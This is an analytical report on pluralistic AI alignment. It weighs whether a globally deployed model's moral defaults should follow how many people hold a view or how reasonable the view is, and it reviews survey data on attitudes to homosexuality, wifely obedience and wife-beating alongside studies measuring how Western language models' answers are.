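# Prevalence or reasonableness: which moral views a globally deployed AI should accommodate

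## The question and four test cases

Pluralistic alignment is the branch of AI research concerned with how a system should behave towards people who disagree about values. It matters for large language models because a developer usually trains one model and offers it nearly everywhere, so the same system answers a teacher in Stockholm and a trader in Lagos. Users and the businesses that build products on a model can tell it how to treat a contested moral question. When neither has done so, the model follows its default, which its developer chose or at least trained into it. Some moral views held by hundreds of millions of people, including conservative religious views on sex and family, look illiberal to people who set these defaults. Does the number of people who hold such a view give the model a reason to accommodate it, or does only the view's reasonableness count?

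A user in Lagos or Jakarta asks whether same-sex relations are wrong and adds nothing else. In Pew Research Center's *Americans especially likely to view fellow citizens as morally bad* (2026), a report on surveys in 25 countries, 96% of Nigerians and 93% of Indonesians called homosexuality morally wrong, against 39% of Americans and 5% of Swedes. An AI that answered "yes" by default would suit most of the user's neighbours and appal most people in Stockholm, and one that answered "no" would do the reverse. Listing the opinions without giving a verdict can also displease both sides, though it looks safer. A pastor who thinks scripture settles the matter will see it as evasive, and a gay man may well resent seeing his equality presented as one opinion among several.

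The developer could set a different default for each country, but where people live is a poor guide to their moral views. Some Nigerians do not share the majority's view, and some people who ask this question in Lagos are gay. Gabriel (2020) adds in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, a philosophical paper from the AI company DeepMind, that advanced AI may be hard to divide by territory at all, much as the internet's basic protocols shape its use everywhere despite governments' efforts to localise it.

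In a 2022 paper on training language models with human feedback, OpenAI's researchers conceded that nobody can align a system to everyone's preferences at once (quoted in Peter and Devlin 2025, *Decentralising LLM Alignment*). They had aligned their model to one reference group, and admitted that it reflected their own preferences and those of the workers who labelled the data. Any default will reflect somebody's preferences, so the developer needs a reason for choosing those preferences over others.

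This report considers prevalence and reasonableness as two possible reasons for an AI to accommodate a moral view. Prevalence is the share or number of people in a stated population who hold the view. The population must be stated because prevalence can vary widely between populations. In Ipsos' *International Women's Day 2026* (2026), 66% of online adults in Indonesia agreed that a wife should always obey her husband, compared with 4% in Sweden and an average of 20% across 29 countries. A view is reasonable if it is fit for people to hold or act on when they disagree with others but owe them fair terms. Philosophers have proposed competing tests of reasonableness, of which John Rawls's is the best known. Reasonableness differs from truth, since one can think a neighbour's religion false and still think her reasonable for holding it.

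Finally, an illiberal view is one that ranks some people's freedom or equal standing below another value, such as religious duty or family authority. This definition leaves open whether an illiberal view can also be reasonable, which is a large part of the dispute.

### Five levels of accommodation

Accommodation is any way a model's behaviour makes room for a view. People who argue about it often have quite different behaviour in mind, so this section separates five levels. The sample replies all concern the view that same-sex relations are wrong.

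| Level | Sample reply |
|---|---|
| Describing the view fairly | "Many Christians and Muslims believe that God reserves sex for a husband and wife, and they read their scriptures as forbidding it between men. Other believers read the same passages differently." |
| Withholding a verdict on it | "People disagree deeply about this. I can take you through the arguments, but I'd rather not tell you which side is right." |
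| Assisting a user who lives by it | "Here is a draft of your talk on chastity for the youth group. It follows your church's teaching." |
| Endorsing it | "Yes, it is wrong." |
| Acting on it against other people | "I have sorted the forty tenancy applications and rejected the two from male couples, as you asked." |

An argument that supports accommodating a view at one level can fail to support it at the next. The case for describing a view fairly rests on accuracy, which is as useful to a reader in Berlin who finds the view repugnant as to the believer in Lagos. But accuracy is no reason to withhold a verdict, since a historian can describe a slaveholder's reasoning faithfully and still call it wrong. Withholding a verdict needs a further reason, for example that people of good faith disagree on the matter, or that one system should not push millions of users the same way. It can also mislead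 users by making a settled question look open.

Measurements of political answers give a similar result. *Coordinates of Capability*, a 2026 proposal for evaluating language models, separates the position a model leans towards from the range of views it covers. It reports a finding by Poole-Dayan and colleagues that wider coverage of legitimate viewpoints is moderately correlated with lower scores for political neutrality. A developer whose model describes views fairly therefore cannot assume that the model is also neutral.

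Assistance is justified differently, by the user's freedom to live by her own convictions. That justification is strong when a woman wants help keeping vows she chose, and it does not require the model to agree with her. For the same reason, it does not support endorsement, where the model presents the view as true. It also counts against a user's request that the model act on his view at other people's expense. The rejected tenants have convictions and freedom too, and they did not consent. Gabriel cites a rule of this kind, John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which holds that people may act as they wish unless they harm someone else.

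The burden on people other than the user roughly increases from the top of the table to the bottom, but the levels do not form a strict sequence. A model can give its verdict and still assist ("I don't share this view, but here is the draft").

### Four test cases

Four moral claims serve as test cases from here on:

- (A) Sex between people of the same sex is morally wrong.
- (B) A wife should obey her husband.
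- (C) A husband is sometimes justified in hitting his wife.
- (D) Killing animals for food is wrong.

The four cases differ in whom they burden. A condemns what consenting adults do with each other. B gives a husband authority over his wife, though she may accept this as her own duty. C permits violence against someone. D would have most people give up something they do every day for the sake of animals, which cannot take part in the argument.

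The word "sometimes" in C follows how survey researchers ask about wife-beating. UNICEF's *Attitudes and social norms on violence* describes the standard indicator, which counts anyone who thinks a husband is justified in beating his wife in at least one of five circumstances, such as when she burns the food or refuses sex. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) index of bias against women similarly counts any level of agreement that a man may beat his wife, according to the *GSNI 2023 technical note* (2023). UNDP's *Decade of Stagnation* (2023) puts the worldwide figure at 25%. UNICEF cautions that such answers do not necessarily amount to approval of wife-beating and treats them as a sign of how far a society accepts it. C is therefore a weaker claim than "wife-beating is fine", and more people hold it.

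D is included because it is unpopular. In Pew Research Center's *What Do Americans Consider Immoral?* (2026), 96% of US adults called eating meat morally acceptable or not a moral issue. The survey covered only one country, and the question was about eating meat rather than killing animals, but the result gives a rough idea of how few people support D.

In the grid below, a view is "widely held" if roughly a fifth of people or more accept it across the countries surveyed. It need not be a majority view. A majority accepted A in only six of the 25 countries Pew Research Center surveyed, and B in only three of the 29 Ipsos surveyed. D is in the lower row based only on the American figure.

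| | Reasonable | Unreasonable |
|---|---|---|
| **Widely held** | A? B? | C, A? B? |
| **Not widely held** | D | (none of the four) |

C and D are easier to place. C seems to fail, because a test built on fair terms between people who disagree could hardly pass a view that permits one of them to hit the other. D requires restraint, and a meat-eater can follow the reasons for it without accepting them, so it seems reasonable, at least as a view to hold and live by. Whether a law could reasonably force it on everyone is a separate question.

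A and B appear in both columns because their placement is disputed. One view of A is that thoughtful people differ about sexual ethics, and that a believer who condemns same-sex relations but leaves gay people alone treats nobody unfairly. Another is that the condemnation itself marks gay people as lesser, however the believer acts. B divides in a similar way, because the sentence "a wife should obey her husband" covers both a wife who exercises her freedom by promising obedience out of her own faith and a husband who takes freedom from her by citing the same doctrine to overrule her.

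A developer who considered only prevalence would accommodate C, which a quarter of people accept in some form, more than D. A developer who considered only reasonableness would do the reverse. For A and B, the answer depends on the column and to some extent on the row, because these views are widely held in Indonesia but not in Sweden.

### Three kinds of pluralism

Computer scientists have faced the same choice in a more technical form. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) defines three ways a model can be pluralistic.

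An Overton-pluralistic model should respond to a query x with W(x), the set of all reasonable answers to x, and nothing else. The name comes from the Overton window, a political science term for the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time. Asked the Lagos question, the model would present the religious objection, the liberal reply and any other reasonable answers.

A steerably pluralistic model can be asked to respond from a specified perspective, such as that of a culture or a school of thought, and its response faithfully reflects that perspective. For example, a user could ask how a Nigerian Pentecostal or a secular Swede would answer a question.

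Under distributional pluralism, a model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. A model matched to Nigeria's adults would answer "wrong" about 96 times in 100, and one matched to Sweden's adults about 5 times. Sorensen and colleagues recommend this mainly for simulating populations, for example to pilot a survey, and note that a general-purpose chatbot has no obvious population to match.

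These definitions correspond loosely to the levels of accommodation. Overton pluralism is mostly fair description, and steering is a form of assistance. If distributional pluralism were used as a rule for answering individual users, the AI would endorse a view chosen at random, weighted by how common each view is. Most users in Lagos would be told that same-sex relations are wrong, and a few would be told that they are not.

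Distributional pluralism relies on prevalence alone. Sorensen and colleagues recognize the danger that a common opinion will come out often even when it is harmful, and they suggest restricting the output to a window of reasonable answers. Overton pluralism is supposed to supply that window, but their definition of "reasonable" also depends partly on prevalence. An answer is reasonable if there is suggestive though inconclusive evidence for it, *or* if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it, subject to possible restrictions from above, such as safety rules. A quarter of humanity is a significant swath, so C qualifies under the second criterion, and only a safety rule can exclude it. D has no such numbers in the United States and would have to qualify on its arguments.

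Another difficulty is who decides which views are defensible. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes two scores for an Overton-style answer, both relative to a reference set of viewpoints that people support or regard as defensible. Coverage is the share of the reference set that the answer includes, and validity is the share of the answer that appears in the reference set. As an invented example, suppose a reply offers three positions on the Lagos question. A Nigerian panel accepts only the first two as defensible, and a Swedish panel accepts only the third. The same reply has complete coverage for both panels, but its validity is two thirds for the Nigerian panel and one third for the Swedish panel. The paper suggests letting the reference set vary by group, which shows how the scores depend on the group but leaves open which group should set a default.

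Steering only partly avoids the dispute. The user picks the perspective, but someone still has to decide which perspectives the model will adopt. Sorensen and colleagues grant that this raises the same problems of subjectivity and arbitrariness as deciding which answers are reasonable. Steering also cannot help with the original query, because the user in Lagos did not specify a perspective.

### Fair principles amid disagreement

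The developer therefore has to justify a default to people who will keep disagreeing about its morality. Gabriel gave the standard statement of this problem in 2020. He argues that the central task is to find fair principles for AI that people can endorse on reflection despite their different moral beliefs, and that searching for the one true moral theory is the wrong place to start, for two reasons. First, every major theory, at least in the Western traditions, either has strongly counterintuitive implications in some known cases or leaves too much undetermined. Second, even someone who had found the true theory could not expect to convince everyone else by evidence and argument, so building it into a powerful technology would mean imposing it on them.

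Gabriel also rejects choosing moral views by how many people hold them, because widely held beliefs about what we ought to do could be mistaken. He adds that where a practice is oppressive or harmful to human life, developers may need to build in constraints even if the practice has wide support in a given society. This bears directly on C. He still thinks agreement matters, but it has to be agreement on principles for a particular subject, and people must be able to reach it from different religious and philosophical starting points. His leading candidate is human rights, which he thinks can be justified within African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions, in each tradition's own terms.

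How much room this leaves for A and B is unclear. Gabriel asks whether the data from which an AI learns values should exclude the behaviour of unreasonable people, and gives fundamentalists as his example. Many people who hold A might be put in that category before anyone had examined their view. The approach also starts from the conviction that people are free and equal. A man who holds B may accept this for citizens but deny it for spouses, or he may say that husband and wife are equal in worth but not in authority. Either way, he has grounds to ask whether a procedure that starts from that conviction is fair to him.

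## Counting how many people hold a view

Anyone who argues that a view belongs in a model's defaults because it is popular must first measure its popularity. The result depends heavily on choices that seem merely technical. For example, the share of people who condemn homosexuality ranges from 35% to 59%, depending on how one combines the same national figures and whether one includes China.

### Whose views to count

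A claim about humanity must cover all the world's adults. A developer might care more about the people who can access its product, or those who use it, and these groups probably think differently. Pew Research Center asked about nine behaviours in its 2025 surveys, and on nearly all of them adults with less education were more likely to say "morally unacceptable". Older adults were generally more likely than younger ones to condemn homosexuality. If a chatbot's users in Lagos are younger and better educated than their neighbours, fewer of them will hold A than the 96% Pew found among Nigerian adults, though probably not far fewer. The Ipsos figures for B cover only adults who are online, who may differ from the population in the same way, so the 66% for Indonesia may be too low for the country as a whole.

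National figures also hide large differences between men and women and between religious groups. In Greece, 30% of adults call homosexuality morally unacceptable, but the share is 40% among men and 20% among women. Religious differences are larger than gender differences in the United States, where 59% of Protestants say homosexuality is wrong, compared with 34% of Catholics.

Another option is to count only the people whom a view burdens. This often wouldn't lower support for C. In many of the Demographic and Health Surveys, which interview households mostly in poorer countries, women are at least as likely as men to accept wife-beating. In Nigeria's 2018 survey, 28% of women and 21% of men thought a husband was justified in beating his wife in at least one of the listed circumstances. In India's 2019–21 National Family Health Survey, the shares were 45% and 44%. Asking the burdened group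 is harder for A, since a national sample contains few openly gay people, and impossible for D.

### Choosing a survey

Two large programmes cover A. Pew's is the more recent. It interviewed 28,333 adults in 24 countries between January and April 2025 and took its American figure on homosexuality from a separate survey of 8,937 people that May. It offered three answers: morally acceptable, morally unacceptable, and not a moral issue. (The American version said "morally wrong".)

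The World Values Survey (2024), a research network that has run since 1981, covers more countries. Its seventh wave comprises 64 surveys from 2017 to 2022 with more than 80,000 respondents, most of them interviewed face to face at home. Respondents rate homosexuality from 1, "never justifiable", to 10, "always justifiable". An eighth wave began in January 2024 and was planned to run until 2026. The European Values Study, the network's European sister project, started a new round in December 2025, according to its *Survey 2026*. Until those results are out, the latest answers on the 10-point scale are four to nine years old.

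The table compares the two programmes in seven countries. Most of the right-hand column comes from *Justifiability of homosexuality*, a page on Equaldex, a website that tracks LGBT rights. The page counts answers from 1 to 3 as "not justifiable".

| Country | Morally unacceptable or wrong (Pew, 2025) | Answered 1 to 3 out of 10 (values surveys, 2017–22 unless stated) |
|---|---|---|
| India | 59% | 80% (2010–14) |
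| China | no figure | 80% |
| Indonesia | 93% | 91% |
| Nigeria | 96% | 94% |
| Brazil | 28% | 33% |
| United States | 39% | 23% (2017, unweighted) |
| Germany | 5% | 13% |

The programmes' figures are close for Indonesia and Nigeria. Pew's figure is much higher for the United States and lower for Germany. Part of the German gap may arise because tolerant respondents can answer "not a moral issue" in Pew's survey, an option that a 10-point scale lacks.

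The figures for India are the least certain. Equaldex reports that 48% of Indian respondents answered 1 to 3 in one wave of the World Values Survey, and 80% in the next. Opinion in a country that size rarely moves 32 points in a few years, so some of the jump probably reflects sampling, translation or how interviewers handled people who would not answer. The 59% in Pew's survey warrants some of the same caution.

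There is less data on B and C. Ipsos gives an average of 20% for B, weighting each country equally regardless of population, and UNDP gives a worldwide figure of 25% for C. Regional programmes such as Afrobarometer and Arab Barometer fill some gaps on A. For D, the best available figure is still Pew's for the United States, where at most 4% call eating meat wrong. That is up to about 11 million people, more than all the adults in Sweden. People who appeal to prevalence should say whether they mean a share of the population or a number of people.

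### From countries to a world figure

A plain average adds up the national percentages and divides by the number of countries, so Sweden, with about 8 million adults, counts as much as India, with about a billion. Across Pew's 25 countries, this average is 35% for A.

To estimate the share of people instead, one multiplies each country's percentage by its number of adults, adds up the results and divides by the total number of adults:

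P = (n₁p₁ + n₂p₂ + … + n₂₅p₂₅) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + n₂₅)

Here p is the share of people in a country who hold the view, and n is the number of adults there. The 25 countries have about 2.6 billion adults, based on rounded adult populations that include 1,030 million for India, 270 million for the United States, 203 million for Indonesia, 162 million for Brazil, 120 million for Nigeria and 70 million for Germany. About 1.29 billion of these adults, or 50%, hold A.

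So weighting alone raises the estimate by 15 points. India accounts for much of the increase because it has two fifths of the adults. Without India, the weighted figure is 43%.

Pew's surveys don't include China. Adding its roughly 1,120 million adults, using the 80% from the values surveys, raises the plain average only from 35% to 37%, but the weighted figure from 50% to 59%. The 59% is a rough estimate because the two sets of surveys asked different questions at different times. Still, a world figure can depend heavily on a single survey in a single country.

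A plain average describes the typical country in the sample, which could interest a developer who sets defaults country by country, while the weighted figure describes people. A developer with one default for everyone might reasonably prefer to weight by users, which would give a third result. In an invented example, 40% of users are American, 20% Indian, 20% Brazilian, 10% German, 5% Indonesian and 5% Nigerian. If users are as likely to hold A as their compatriots, 43% of them hold it. A developer that does not offer its model in China could leave China out of this calculation, but a claim about humanity would have to include it.

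### Where to draw the line on a scale

Pew's respondents choose a category themselves, but the World Values Survey uses a numerical scale, so the analyst has to decide which scores count as condemnation. Equaldex counts scores up to 3. Our World in Data's *Share of people who think homosexuality is never or rarely justified* (2025) uses the same family of surveys but counts scores up to 4.

The effect of the cut-off is visible in the counts of answers for single countries, such as World Values Survey's *Justifiable* (2024) for the United States and World Values Survey's *Justifiable* (2023) for Germany. The World Values Survey gives the same breakdown for Taiwan. These are raw counts, not weighted to make each sample match its population, so they illustrate the effect better than they describe each country.

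| Who counts as condemning homosexuality | United States, 2017 | Germany, 2017–18 | Taiwan, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those who answered 1 | 17% | 10% | 29% |
| 1 to 3 | 23% | 13% | 42% |
| 1 to 4 | 25% | 14% | 46% |
| 1 to 5 | 42% | 24% | 72% |

Raising the highest score counted as opposition from 3 to 4 hardly matters, but raising it from 4 to 5 turns Taiwan's opponents from a minority into a large majority, because a quarter of respondents there chose 5. Many of them may have meant "I'm in two minds" or "it depends", since 5 looks like the middle of a scale from 1 to 10. The scale has no exact middle, though, and 5 is in the lower half, so an analyst who splits it evenly counts them all as opponents. It is better to report the whole distribution, or at least the results for two cut-offs.

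The same problem arises when comparing views. UNDP's rule for C counts anyone who answers 2 or higher on a scale of this kind as holding the view. By that rule, 81% of the Americans in the sample accept homosexuality to some degree, but 48% do if one counts only answers from 8 to 10. UNDP's 25% for C is therefore a generous count, and comparing it with a figure for A that counts only firm condemnation would not fairly show how many times more common A is.

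### Different questions, different views

A person can think homosexuality is morally wrong without thinking it should be illegal or objecting to a gay neighbour. Nine in ten Americans told Pew that an affair by a married person is morally wrong, but this doesn't imply that they want people prosecuted for affairs. The World Values Survey has separate questions on whether homosexuality is justifiable, whether homosexuals are unwelcome as neighbours, and whether homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples.

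Surveys in India show how much answers about law and morality can differ. SabrangIndia's *53% of Adults in India Support Legalisation of Same-Sex Marriages* (2023) reports that 53% of Indian adults supported legalising same-sex marriage in a 2023 Pew survey. Two years later, 59% told Pew that homosexuality was morally unacceptable. If opinion did not shift much in between, at least 12% must hold both views, since the two groups add up to 112%. The real overlap could be much larger. A developer who read the 59% as opposition to gay people's legal rights would be wrong about many of them.

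Even the moral question is less precise than A. "Homosexuality" can mean an attraction or an act, and Catholic teaching, for one, condemns only the act. Some respondents may also object to homosexuality as part of a broader sexual conservatism, such as an objection to any sex outside marriage. In the World Values Survey's 2018 survey of China, 93% of respondents chose 1 to 3 on casual sex, compared with 80% on homosexuality.

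A survey on moral wrongness can support a claim about how many people would recognise their own view in a fair description of A, but not about how many would want a landlord's software to turn away gay couples.

### The two-billion estimate

Such figures already appear in the debate about AI. In *Position*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue against aligning AI to aggregated human preferences. They put the number of adults who reject "LGBT acceptance" at "well over two billion" by adding up the populations of countries where surveys show that a majority rejects it.

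That counts every adult in a country as holding a view because most of them do. In Pew's 2025 data, six countries had majorities for A: India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, South Korea and Turkey. Together they have about 1.49 billion adults, but only about 1.01 billion of them hold A. The method therefore counts about 480 million people as holding a view they did not express, over 400 million of them in India.

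The method also misses about 280 million adults who hold A in the other 19 countries, including more than 100 million Americans. This undercount happens to cancel part of the overcount, so the total for these 25 countries is about 16% too high. But the method is fragile. If India's share fell from 59% to 49%, the true number of holders would drop by about 100 million, while the estimate would drop by more than a billion.

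The total is probably not far off, at least if the view in question is A. Counting actual holders gives 1.29 billion in Pew's countries and, using survey answers from 1 to 3, another 0.9 billion in China. Pakistan, Russia, Ethiopia and Iran bring the sum to roughly 2.5 billion, before adding Egypt, Bangladesh and many smaller countries. But the result depends heavily on China, without which the sum is about 1.6 billion, and Kazeev and Phan place the majorities only in the Middle East and North Africa, sub-Saharan Africa and "parts of Eurasia".

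A more serious problem is that the surveys Kazeev and Phan cite used different questions. Pew Research Center (2020) asked whether society should accept homosexuality, while Afrobarometer's standard question is about having homosexuals as neighbours. Adding up the results therefore does not give the number of people who hold any one view. Kazeev and Phan then say that a locally faithful system would have to accommodate these people, "for example by treating same-sex attraction as pathology", or else reject the local majority. But none of the survey questions was about whether same-sex attraction is an illness. Two billion is a fair rough estimate of how many people disapprove of homosexuality, but it is not evidence of how many want a model to treat it as a disease.

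### Missing countries and missing answers

The 25 countries in Pew Research Center's 2025 surveys hold less than half of the world's adults, and ten of them are European. Large countries with high rates of condemnation are absent. In 2013, 95% of respondents in Egypt, 87% in Pakistan and 97% in Jordan told Pew that society should not accept homosexuality, but none of these countries was in the 2025 surveys. The unweighted average rate of condemnation is 51% across the 88 societies that Equaldex lists, compared with 35% across Pew's 25 countries. The questions differ, but the choice of countries probably explains much of the gap.

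Figures for China need particular care. Pew Research Center's 2013 results showed 57% of respondents there against accepting homosexuality, but in May 2014 Pew reissued *The Global Divide on Homosexuality* (2014) without the Chinese data, so the older version contains a withdrawn figure.

Some people in a sample may not answer a question. World Values Survey's *Justifiable* (2021) shows that 412 of 1,991 Chinese respondents gave no valid answer about homosexuality in 2007, as did 602 of 2,002 Indian respondents in 2001. If, for example, 60% of the Chinese respondents who answered had condemned it, the share among everyone interviewed could be anywhere from 48% to 68%, depending on how many of those who didn't answer agreed. Non-response was much lower in the recent American and German surveys, at about 2% and 3%.

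Researchers can make this worse when they process the data. In *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models*, Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025) compared language models with country scores averaged from World Values Survey answers. They describe setting "don't know", "no answer" and "not asked" to 0 before averaging, so that these would not distort the results. But the scale starts at 1, so a person who declines to answer counts as more condemning than one who says "never justifiable". If the people who answered averaged 5 and a fifth of respondents gave no answer, the country's score would drop to 4. The usual remedy is to leave such people out of the average and report how many there were.

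### Whether people say what they think

The last difficulty is that respondents may not answer candidly. In Pew's surveys, Nigerians, Indonesians and Indians answered in person, Germans and Swedes by phone, and most Americans online. People in countries with high condemnation thus often answered in front of a stranger, sometimes with relatives in earshot. Kazeev and Phan cite a count of 67 countries that criminalise consensual same-sex activity. A tolerant person in one of those countries has a reason to give the expected answer.

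A list experiment avoids this by hiding each person's answer. The researcher randomly splits the sample in half. People in one half see, say, four harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. The other half see the same four plus the sensitive one. If the first half agree with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.5, the difference of 0.4 means about 40% agree with the sensitive statement, though nobody can tell who. The researcher then compares this with the share who admit to agreeing when asked directly. The method assumes the extra statement does not change how people answer the others. It also needs large samples. With 1,000 people in each half and a typical spread of answers, the margin of error is about 9 points, roughly three times that of a direct question.

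Coffman, Coffman and Ericson ran an experiment of this kind on 2,516 Americans and published it in 2013 as *The Size of the LGBT Population and the Magnitude of Anti-Gay Sentiment Are Substantially Underestimated*. Participants whose answers the list concealed were 67% more likely to disapprove of having an openly gay manager than those who answered directly, even though the direct questions were anonymous and asked on a computer. The sample was not nationally representative, and disapproving of a gay manager is not the same as holding A. Still, the result suggests American surveys understate hostility to gay people.

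That correction does not carry over to Nigeria. Where condemnation is the respectable answer, tolerant people probably hide their view out of fear, so direct questions would overstate A. How much this could change the result depends on the size of the reported majority. If one in five Nigerians who condemn homosexuality did so only to satisfy the interviewer, 77% would still hold A. In India, one in six would be enough to turn the majority into a minority.

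## Measuring how Western a model's answers are

A developer that knows how many people hold A still has to measure how far its model's answers are from theirs. Researchers do this by treating the model as one more survey respondent and comparing its answers with those of people in each country. They call a close match cultural alignment. Most of their studies find that models answer like people in WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) countries.

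### From a survey question to a distance

In the standard method, a researcher gives the model questions from a survey such as the World Values Survey, with the same answer options. She asks each question many times, because a model chooses its words partly at random and its answers can vary. She then compares the share of runs that end in each option with the share of people who chose that option in, say, Nigeria, and averages the result over all the questions. After repeating this for every country, she ranks the countries by how closely their answers match the model's.

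Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, draw as many answers from the model as the survey has respondents in the country, a step they take from Atari and colleagues' *Which Humans?* (2023). They then compare the two sets of answers with the Jensen–Shannon measure. If pᵢ is the share of the model's answers that fall on option i, qᵢ is the share of the country's answers, and mᵢ is the average of the two, the divergence is

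JS = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ)

The divergence is 0 when the model's answers and the country's answers have the same distribution, and 1 when they have no answers in common. Similarity is 1 minus the divergence, although some researchers use 1 minus its square root.

Here is an invented example with three options.

| Is homosexuality justifiable? | Model | Country X | Country Y |
|---|---|---|---|
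| Yes | 80% | 60% | 10% |
| It depends | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Never | 0% | 20% | 70% |

The average shares for the model and Country X are 70%, 20% and 10%. The model's term is 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.7), or 0.154. "It depends" adds nothing because the shares are equal, and "never" adds nothing because the model never gave that answer. The country's term is 0.6 × log₂(0.6/0.7) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.1), or 0.067. The average of the two terms is 0.11, so the similarity is 0.89. The same calculation for Country Y gives a similarity of 0.43, so the model counts as closer to X.

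The measure ignores the order of the options. If a model always says "yes", a country where everyone says "it depends" is just as far away as one where everyone says "never". It also favours countries whose people agree with each other. Suppose a model always answers that homosexuality is not wrong. Pew's 2025 figures give a similarity of 0.97 for Sweden, 0.77 for the United States and 0.12 for Nigeria, if everyone who didn't call it wrong counts as agreeing with the model. Most Americans give the model's answer, but the model still scores as much closer to Sweden than to the United States because Americans are divided.

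### Where models end up

In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023), Durmus and colleagues compared models' survey answers directly with people's. Tao, Viberg and colleagues published *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* the same year and later extended it to newer models. It now covers five versions of OpenAI's GPT, released between 2020 and 2024.

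Tao and colleagues measured distances on the Inglehart–Welzel map instead of using the Jensen–Shannon measure. Political scientists use this map to place countries by their values, based on ten survey questions. One axis runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which include tolerance of foreigners, gender equality and acceptance of different sexual orientations. The other runs from traditional to secular values, and people in secular societies are more accepting of divorce, abortion and euthanasia. The researchers told each model that it was an average human being, asked the ten questions in ten slightly different wordings, and measured the straight-line distance from the model's position to that of each of 107 countries and territories.

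GPT-4o's answers were at a distance of 0.20 from Finland's and 0.21 from Andorra's, but 3.95 from Ghana's and 4.10 from Jordan's. All five of these older models leaned towards self-expression values, which include tolerance. They differed more on the axis from traditional to secular values, where GPT-3 and GPT-4 were close to the global average.

Newer models from more developers lean a similar way. In June 2026 The Economist gave the World Values Survey questionnaire to 25 leading models, including Chinese and French ones. According to Il Post's *I chatbot sono moderatamente progressisti* (2026), 24 of them were in the half of the map with the more tolerant countries. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Flash went further in that direction than Sweden. None of the models matched the values of Latin American or African countries. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025), which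 tested ten models on 63 survey items in 11 languages, also found very similar patterns whatever a model's country of origin. The models' answers were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan.

*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026), a study from Ghent University, compares models with individual people instead of country averages. The researchers used the European Social Survey of 2023–24, with 50,116 respondents in 29 European countries and Israel. They chose it over the World Values Survey partly because models have probably seen that survey's questions and results during training. They put 47 questions about values and opinions to ten commercial models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4. They asked each question 20 times, in English, and took each model's most frequent answer.

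For each question, a person's score is 1 − d/n, where d is the gap between her answer and the model's and n is the number of options. If she answers 3 on a ten-point scale and the model answers 8, the score is 1 − 5/10 = 0.5. Unlike the Jensen–Shannon measure, this score depends on how far apart two answers are on the scale.

Swedes had the highest scores and Bulgarians the lowest, with a gap of 0.09, or a little under one point on a ten-point question. Scores also rose with education and income, and fell with religiosity. Muslims had the lowest average of any social group in the study, 0.035 below the general average and about 0.05 below Protestants. When the researchers reweighted each country's sample to have roughly the same mix of characteristics such as age, income and religion, the differences between countries hardly shrank. A secular graduate in Sofia may therefore be closer to the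 models than her neighbours are, but farther from them than a similar person in Stockholm.

Scores varied more between models than between countries, from 0.58 for GPT-5.5 to 0.75 for Claude Opus 4.7. Wightman and colleagues point out that the two highest-scoring models, Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, tend to answer at the midpoint of the scale, which is never far from anyone's answer. If opinion were spread evenly over five options, a model that always chose the middle one would average 0.76 and a model that always chose an end would average 0.60. A model can therefore score well by answering near the middle, so Opus's higher score doesn't show that it is much better aligned with Europeans.

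### Homosexuality, abortion, divorce and gender roles

The averages combine questions on trust and taxes with questions on sex, and models don't lean equally on all of them. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, separated the topics. They took 13 behaviours that the World Values Survey and the European Values Study ask about in identical words, and had OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini rate how justifiable each one is on the surveys' 10-point scale. They asked ten times in each language that interviewers had used in a country, and weighted each language's answers by the share of that country's interviews held in it. For Nigeria, the weights are 55% English, 28% Hausa, 14% Yoruba and 3% Igbo.

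On homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, the model's ratings clustered in the range typical of WEIRD countries whatever the language. These topics account for most of the overall shrinkage in moral distance between WEIRD countries and the rest. People in WEIRD countries accept these behaviours more than others do, so a rating in their range should be more permissive than a typical Nigerian's. One passage of the paper instead describes the model as more restrictive than non-Western populations on these topics, which conflicts with the paper's own discussion.

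The model's ratings of bribery, tax cheating and fare-dodging were harsher than people's almost everywhere, including in the West. On political violence, its ratings varied more between countries than people's do. It is therefore hard to call gpt-4o-mini's answers Western in general, though the description fits fairly well on sexual ethics and family matters, the topics closest to A.

Other studies support A. *LLMs and Cultural Values* found fairly neutral answers on most topics and progressive ones on a few, such as social tolerance. Wightman and colleagues report that on questions about gender equality, homophobia and same-sex couples, most of their ten models declined to answer or answered in favour of equal rights. They suspect these questions partly explain religious respondents' low scores. Chinese origin seems to make little difference. Mediafax's *ChatGPT are o orientare politică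 vizibilă* reports that many Chinese models give progressive answers on same-sex marriage, even though they avoid subjects such as Taiwan's independence.

The one clear result for C comes from an old model, GPT-3.5. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, its answer to whether it can be justified for a man to beat his wife was "never". In New Zealand, the country closest to the model, 91% of respondents gave the same answer, compared with 23% in Tajikistan. But GPT-3.5's answers also supported the statements that a man should always know where his wife or girlfriend is and that men rather than women should provide for the family. Those statements are close to B, so a model's answers can reject violence against wives while accepting a husband's authority over them.

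### Telling a model which country to answer for

The simplest way to reduce the Western lean is cultural prompting, in which the user or developer tells the model whose views to represent. Tao and colleagues changed their instruction from "an average human being" to one born and living in a named country, and asked the same ten questions again. With GPT-4o, the average distance between the model's answers and a country's fell from 2.42 to 1.57. For Jordan it fell from 4.10 to 0.36, about as close as the model was to Western Europe without cultural prompting.

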